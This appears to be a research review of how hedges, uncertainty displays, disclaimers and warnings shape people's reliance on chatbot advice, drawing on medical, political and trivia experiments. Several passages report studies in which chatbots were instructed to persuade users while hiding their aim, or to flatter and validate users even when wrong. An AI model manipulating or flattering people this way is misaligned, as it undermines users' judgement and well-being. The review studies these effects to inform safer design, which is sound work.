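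The finding is useful to designers but also worrying. If people trust a medium hedge most regardless of accuracy, a company could add one to every answer and win their trust without helping them find errors. The players' better performance suggests that tone has some value, perhaps because mild doubt made them think about a suggestion without discarding it. Xu and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

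A model can also show its uncertainty visually, but more detail about uncertainty does not necessarily make users more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw a diagram of the argument that scored the main claim and each point for or against it. A fourth saw the answers with the less certain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

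The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose for right and wrong answers alike, so accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that the shading provided local reassurance. If a few words are red, the rest may look verified, much as the prescribing software reassured medical students when it showed no alert. The shading was also a poor guide to truth because it showed how probable each word was as the next word. A model may give a word a low probability because a synonym would have worked just as well.

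The diagrams did not change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. People who saw them followed links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw only the answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere. The diagrams may also have helped them decide which answers to check, since they searched for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group that saw only the answers showed no significant difference of this kind.

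The whole-answer scores had the least useful effect. They lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change agreement or the amount of checking. Accuracy was 61.7% with these scores and 65.7% without any scores, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagrams lowered people's confidence further, to 3.96, and also did not improve accuracy.

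These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because each format also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different picture to show it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since the methods differ in practice. They also did not correct the model's overconfidence, and better estimates might have produced better decisions. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half the questions wrong.

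### The same hedge in another language

Hedges that work in English may have less effect in languages where hedging is routine, because listeners have good reason to discount them. Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers in ordinary conversation, and so does GPT-4o when it answers in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues had it state its confidence, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English.

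To test this, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and gave them difficult geography questions in both that language and English. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", so they had only the wording to judge when they chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. Because each person worked in two languages, differences between people cannot explain the results. Participants relied on confident wording 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, while French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

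Rathi and colleagues measure risk by multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are the risk per confidently worded answer, and GPT-4o gives fewer such answers in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese users are misled more often overall. The reliance results do show, however, that a hedge can reduce reliance less once it is translated.

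People tend to rely on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on confident ones. In the 100-answer example this would be reasonable, because the chatbot would have hedged most of its errors. But when a chatbot seldom hedges, nearly all its errors are in plain answers, and people trust them just as readily.

### Learning what a hedge means

People who use a chatbot for months might learn to adjust for its overconfidence or underconfidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Each saw a cloud of coloured dots for one second, then an AI's judgment of which colour was most common, with its confidence as a percentage. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours were equally common, so participants had only the confidence figures to go on. Over 50 rounds, accuracy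 rose from 62% to 86% with an AI that reported sensible confidence, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one.

The researchers explain this with a simple model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate that it is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how far the person's estimate was from the truth. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* rose to about 2.8. On these averages, people at first took a stated confidence of 66% to mean about a 73% chance that the AI was right, but later took it to mean about a 50% chance.

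A fourth group used an AI that was right more often when it reported lower confidence. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never learned to interpret the AI's confidence figures, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who didn't learn mostly ended up ignoring the figures.

So users can adapt to a chatbot that consistently sounds too sure or too doubtful, as long as its confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy. Practice wouldn't help with a chatbot that hedges everything equally, because its hedges don't vary with its accuracy. The experiment also made learning easier than it would be with ordinary hedges. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from the numbers alone, far more than a typical "may" or "probably" allows. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning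 harder. For example, someone who takes ibuprofen after a hedged answer and feels fine hasn't learned whether the answer was right, because any kidney damage might not show for some time.

### When a hedge improves the decision

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges raised users' accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right, compared with unhedged answers in the same group. As a rough estimate, at those rates, impersonal hedges improve overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of hedged answers are wrong. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of hedged answers are wrong.

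If the chatbot hedged all 100 answers, either kind of hedge would lower users' accuracy, because only 10% of the answers are wrong. If it hedged only the 20 doubtful answers, of which 40% are wrong, first-person hedges would help slightly and impersonal ones would make little difference. The error rates above which hedging helps are uncertain, because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and people might react differently to a system that is usually right. These thresholds may also be too high, since neither group that saw hedges did worse on the AI's right answers than the group that saw none.

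The estimate also depends on what users can do when they doubt an answer. In that experiment they could search the web, and some did so when they saw a hedge. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues they could not, and even well-placed hedges improved their judgment of the answers without improving their decisions. Hedges are therefore most likely to help when a model reserves them for its doubtful answers and the user can check the answer or has a safer option. A uniform hedge, or an uncertainty score that the user can't act on, mostly just makes people less sure. None of these experiments combined consistently well-placed hedges with a practical way to check the answers, so it is unknown how much the best hedges could help.

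## Whether standing disclaimers and warnings work

A disclaimer under every answer, like a hedge on every answer, cannot show users which answers are wrong. At most, it can make them warier in general, so that they check more often or choose a safer option. It works only if they notice the disclaimer, understand it, believe it applies to them and act on it, and each step can fail.

### Noticing the warning

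Users can miss the health disclaimer on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In 2026 the Guardian found that Google showed no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. The warning appeared only if they clicked "Show more", and then below all the extra text in a smaller, lighter font, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. In its reply, Google did not dispute this, but said that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention when appropriate. Sonali Sharma, who led the study that found a steep decline in disclaimers, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading on.

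The investigation established where Google put the warning, but not how users would have responded to a more prominent one. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that placement had no significant effect on how much they said a disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the highest-rated placement, so the ratings are probably weak evidence of what disclaimers do.

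People's memory of warnings is also unreliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave some participants a chatbot with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Afterwards, 97.8% of them recalled the label, but 29.5% of participants who had seen no label also remembered one.

### Labels and motives

Most people in that experiment probably noticed the label, because it appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout. It still made no detectable difference. The 1,500 British participants each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and their support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The most likely explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since 98–99% of every group said they had been. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers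 to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This label would have met that aim without detectably reducing persuasion.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported silently arguing against the chatbot more.

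The same contrast appears in American research. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed the labels. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning about motives cut persuasion by about 48%. In their two experiments, 3,208 people talked to a chatbot that was instructed to change their political views. The warning explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or present only one side. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

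These are good results for warnings, but the conditions were favourable because every chatbot was trying to persuade, so every warning was relevant. Neither experiment tested whether the same warning would make people resist a chatbot that was giving accurate and useful information, and Orchinik and Rand name this as a question for future work. Their warning mentioned both ordinary mistakes and motives, so the experiments cannot show which part mattered.

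The disclaimer in the painkiller example, "I am an AI and this is not medical advice", resembles the label more than the warning about motives. The user already knows the chatbot is an AI, and the rest of the disclaimer gives no reason to doubt the advice about paracetamol.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may do harm in some settings. New York and California require some chatbots to give these reminders regularly, partly to stop users becoming emotionally dependent. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbot is not human, and often confide in it for that reason. They worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. They base their argument on existing research, not a test of the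 reminders, and accept that reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations.

### Believing that a warning applies

A warning can contain new information and still fail if people don't apply it to themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI. A third group's banner added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group's banner included all of this and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

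The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered ratings of trust and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief in their own rightness by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the first changes were statistically significant, but the sizes are similar, so the warnings may still have a small benefit. The evidence on making amends is clearer. With the strongest warning, people were almost exactly as willing to make amends as they were with no banner.

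Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings failed. People tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, so a general warning about flattery may not seem relevant to the quarrel they have just described. People who saw the warnings also still felt understood and cared for, and flattery may work through that feeling.

The political experiments found almost the opposite. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. One plausible reason is that people in those experiments heard arguments against their own views, so the warning gave them a reason to resist arguments they already disliked. Flattered users have nothing to resist because the chatbot agrees with them. If so, disclaimers will work worst when a chatbot tells people what they hoped to hear, such as that ibuprofen is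 safe to take with their tablets.

### Acting on a warning about errors

The usual chatbot disclaimer is about mistakes, not manipulation or flattery. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested one in a Canadian university course on databases. The 199 students answered a hard question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

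The tutor's explanations were often poor. After using it, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower out of 1, but became more confident in their answers. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks on average, while the others lost 0.14. If the reminders had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, compared with 22), perhaps because they explained their own reasoning more carefully.

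As in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, the advice was bad enough that almost any wariness would have helped. These students also had lecture notes to check it against, but many still disliked being asked to check. Some wanted citations or a guarantee of accuracy instead, and one wanted an assurance that exam mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

The reminders did not significantly change how much students said they trusted the tutor. A warning can apparently affect behaviour without changing what people report. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a warning shown at the moment a chatbot was manipulating people made them comply less often, but they did not report more awareness of the manipulation or flag it more often. Researchers who measure only trust or awareness could miss a warning that works. They could also mistake the lower trust in the flattery experiment for protection.

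In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the wording of warnings about AI mistakes in three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified tissue samples as positive or negative by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI recommended a classification for each of 60 samples. Ten of its recommendations were wrong, always for samples with the same 40/60 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to show whether they had picked up its bias.

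In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Students told nothing increasingly followed the wrong recommendations. By the second half of the assisted samples, they were making significantly more of the AI's errors than students told that 20% were wrong. Students told that 80% were correct did not differ significantly from those told nothing.

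Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the direct comparison does not support this, since the 20% and 80% groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.997). The experiment gives stronger evidence that a specific warning about errors works better than no information. That benefit did not clearly last, because the groups did not differ significantly in their errors on the 40/60 samples once the AI was gone.

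At the end, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3% on average, closer to the true rate of 16.7% than either informed group's estimate. They had a reasonable idea of how often the AI was wrong but had followed its errors anyway. A disclaimer that the AI could be wrong would have added little to what they knew by then, although it might have made them more careful earlier.

In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced how much of the bias people picked up. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. So when people can do a task well themselves, it may be safer to remove a biased AI than to warn them about it. But someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions usually can't work alone instead, because without the chatbot they would need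 another source.

### Too many warnings

Each of these experiments tested a warning over a single session or assignment, but regular users may see the same disclaimer hundreds of times. The best evidence on repeated warnings comes from clinical decision support, software that alerts doctors and other prescribers to possible dangers when they order a drug. Prescribers who see too many alerts may start to dismiss them without much thought, a problem called alert fatigue.

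Prescribers often override alerts, meaning they see the alert and go ahead anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Overriding an alert is often the right decision. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue, since an alert may be a duplicate or concern an exception that the clinician already knows about.

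Two of the studies show how much the danger of overriding alerts can vary. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted only 40% of drug interaction alerts, although most of the unimportant alerts had been screened out. In a sample of overrides by the prescribers who overrode most often, 68.2% were appropriate, and the rest exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, only 29.4% of a sample of overrides of kidney-related drug alerts were appropriate.

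The kidney study also found that prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years overrode 70% of them on average, while those who triggered more overrode 90.5%. Habit may explain the difference. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true alerts as well. But prescribers with many alerts may also treat patients whose long-standing conditions trigger the same unhelpful warning at every visit. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

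A chatbot's standing disclaimer is in one respect worse than a poor drug alert, because it appears whatever the user asks, while even an oversensitive alert responds to something about the drug or the patient. People who notice the disclaimer under good answers have good reason to stop reading it. It is less annoying than an alert, which interrupts a busy prescriber and usually requires a response, but it is probably also easier to overlook. Bo and colleagues, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, caution that the effect of their warnings might weaken with repetition.

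Well-targeted alerts help, as correct alerts did in a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. A chatbot that warned about ibuprofen only when the user mentioned a diuretic would be closer to those alerts than to a standing disclaimer.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Research on human advisers has found that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and those who had to disclose this inflated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt that fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

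In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase the pressure to follow advice. People trusted advice less after an adviser revealed a personal interest in it, but they were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest, and would have denied the adviser a benefit they now knew about. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

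Most of that social pressure should not apply to a chatbot. It loses no commission when users ignore its advice, and they normally decide in private and can change their minds without explaining why. Users who feel attached to a companion chatbot might be an exception. The usual disclaimer also concerns possible errors rather than a conflict of interest. A closer parallel would be a shopping assistant whose owner earned money from the products it recommended.

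In the British experiment on political persuasion, disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced its influence, which suggests that the disclosure didn't put strong pressure on people to comply. But the survey platform made the disclosure, and Sah and colleagues found that this pressure is weaker when a third party discloses. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a friendly chatbot disclosed its own aim mid-conversation.

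The difficulty of discounting advice by the right amount applies more directly to chatbots. People who know that a chatbot makes mistakes still have to guess which answers are wrong, just as people who know that an adviser is biased have to guess how biased. A developer might also feel freer to release unreliable medical advice once it has added a warning, much as the human advisers seem to have felt freer to exaggerate. That is speculation, since these experiments studied individuals, not companies.

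## Why people follow advice they have been told to check

People sometimes have good reason to follow a chatbot's advice without checking it. Checking takes time and can miss mistakes, and most checks only confirm an answer that was already right. But it is hard to tell reasonable deference from deference that leads to avoidable errors.

### When a check is worth making

A user who wants to keep expected losses low should check an answer when

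(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of checking

Suppose that following a wrong answer costs the user 200 units, a check catches half of all errors, and each check costs 15 units of time and trouble. Checking then pays only if the chance of error is above 15%. For the chatbot that gave 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, the result depends on how it hedged:

| Answer | Chance of error | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a check |
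|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer, if the chatbot hedges everything | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| Hedged answer, if the chatbot hedges selectively | 40% | 40 | 15 |
| Unhedged answer, if the chatbot hedges selectively | 2.5% | 2.5 | 15 |

If the chatbot hedges everything, a user who checks all 100 answers spends 1,500 units to save an expected 1,000, and would do better to check none. If it hedges selectively, a user who checks only the 20 hedged answers spends 300 units to save 800. So people who ignore a standing reminder to check everything may be making the right choice.

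The chance of catching an error matters just as much. A layperson who would spot only a tenth of the errors about drug interactions would save 8 units on average by checking even a hedged answer (0.4 × 0.1 × 200), which is too little to justify the check. A pharmacist who would spot nine in ten could save them 18 units at the ordinary 10% error rate, so a phone call would be worthwhile at 15 units or less. Larger losses also justify more checking. If a mistake could damage the user's kidneys, a loss of 2,000 units, a check that caught half of all errors would be worthwhile even for unhedged answers.

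The rule leaves out the chance that checking will lead someone to abandon a right answer, and users rarely know any of the numbers. It can also give the wrong result when one person checks and another bears the loss, as when a busy doctor saves time at the patient's risk. But it provides a standard by which reasonable users should defer less when errors become more likely or more serious, and more when checks become harder.

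*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that the difficulty of checking may also explain why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a suspicious spot that the doctor then inspects. In one trial, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a written diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. In a trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez stresses that nobody has tested this explanation, but the GPT-4 trial shows that people can also defer too little.

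### From aircraft to hospitals

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent and impaired their decisions, according to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine. The paper cites Skitka and colleagues, who argue that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

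*Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Acting on a wrong recommendation in this way is called an error of commission. Many medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues made errors of omission, which means they missed what the system did not flag.

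Specialists can make errors of omission too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's NHS examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

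Hedges are better at preventing errors of commission than errors of omission, because a hedge normally qualifies something the answer states. For example, a hedged warning about ACE inhibitors gives the user no reason to wonder about diuretics if the answer doesn't mention them.

### Wrong suggestions and trained doctors

The usual benchmark for errors of commission is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

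Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The figures also compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings, so the difference includes any help the right suggestions gave. But wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which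 incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

The suggestions in the mammogram experiment were not hedged. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output as a possible safeguard. He also suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions.

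Another safeguard is to teach doctors how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

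Doctors who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. The course did not fully protect these doctors from the errors, but it may have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The researchers varied whether the advice contained errors, not how certain it sounded, so the trial cannot show how hedging would have affected the scores.

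Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by colleagues. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

A single accuracy score can hide how people use advice, because the errors it corrects can outweigh the errors it causes. Two measures separate these effects:

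- **Adoption of right advice:** of the decisions where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Resistance to wrong advice:** of the decisions where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, while someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

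Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. For each one they then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Adoption was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%, so the doctors were neither deferring blindly nor ignoring the system. But both measures depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

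| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible to begin with, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

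The doctors' trust in citations was mostly reasonable. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was wrong 7.1% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer and 34.2% of the time otherwise. With the illustrative figures above, further checking would take 15 units and save, on average, 7 in supported cases and 34 in unsupported ones. A sensible user would therefore skip further checking in supported cases, and would still occasionally accept a wrong answer.

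These doctors had also already checked, by looking at the sources and judging them. Their check failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, so telling them to check more often might not have helped much. They had an advantage over many chatbot users because they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that laypeople and doctors both deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

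CORA gave a single answer with citations and no hedge. If anything, the citations gave the doctors a reason for confidence that a hedge would have taken away.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Access to an AI can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that one AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and let some participants see its answers.

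In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The share of questions declined also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answers appeared automatically, so the effect did not depend on people asking for help.

People with access to the AI were also more confident and less accurate. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average with no money at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that reported accuracy, people in the same conditions got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those experiments used 18 stored AI answers, perhaps two of which would count as correct under the researchers' marking key. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11%, so many participants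 probably did little more than copy.

Small sums of money made people somewhat more careful. The researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In one experiment, this reduced the average number of questions on which people asked for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI access from 2% to 8%. Among people without AI, that share was 41%.

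Judging from the averages in the experiment with automatic AI answers, people without AI lost about 4 cents over the six questions, and people who saw the AI's answers lost about 39 cents. Under these rules, they would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants may have had no way of knowing that, and people who usually get good answers from AI could reasonably have expected them here too. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The experiments show how readily people give an available answer instead of saying "I don't know", but not whether they would do the same when they have less reason to trust the AI.

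Almost all the answers were flat statements, such as that the turtle "is grey". The researchers also counted a participant's hesitant "green?" as an answer, so some of the people who stopped saying "I don't know" may still have been unsure.

### Advice about health, work and relationships

Film trivia has few consequences, but people also report acting on AI advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. The researchers told participants that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution.

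Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. The high figure for hobbies suggests that a chatbot's suggestions can be easy to follow, or that people like to report having followed them. Some participants may have reported things they already planned to do, although participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

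Luettgau and colleagues found little sign that users were more careful when more was at stake, as someone following the checking rule would be. More than 60% of participants followed advice even when it was high-stakes, and 62% did so when their problem was very severe. However, these figures may include people who checked the advice first, since someone who discussed a suggestion with a doctor before acting on it would also have said that they followed it.

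Following the advice was not necessarily over-reliance. The researchers used software to block harmful replies, and on review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. But people who discussed a personal problem had no better well-being at the follow-up than those who talked about hobbies.

Everyone received the instruction to be cautious, so the trial cannot show whether it made people less likely to follow the advice, only that most people followed the advice despite it. The researchers varied the chatbot's safety instructions, how actionable its advice was, and whether it had personal information about the user. Only personal information reliably made a difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. None of these variations tested the effect of how certain the chatbot sounded.

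### Where deference was harder to find

A person who agrees with an AI's mistake may have made the same mistake independently rather than deferred to the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened and generated possible diagnoses in every consultation, but displayed them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of cases where the doctor couldn't.

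On these figures, more than two-thirds of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), although a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing hedged advice, because the display listed several diagnoses and labelled how likely each was. But the researchers counted agreement only with suggestions that the AI had labelled highly likely, so they measured deference to its more confident errors.

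AI rarely misled doctors in a lung pathology trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, in two rounds four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without. Pathologists who had been right without the AI adopted its wrong diagnosis in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings.

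The main reason is that the AI was wrong in just 120 readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error, but they had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, and right in the other 12. They reached the right diagnosis in 26. Even if they had been right without AI in all 26, they would have kept a right diagnosis against wrong advice in at most 26 of 38 readings, or 68%, which is close to the 64.6% for the dermatology doctors. The trial is therefore better evidence that deferring to a very accurate system does little harm than that these pathologists were good at spotting errors. They saw the model's prediction for each case, but the trial did not compare more and less certain ways of presenting it.

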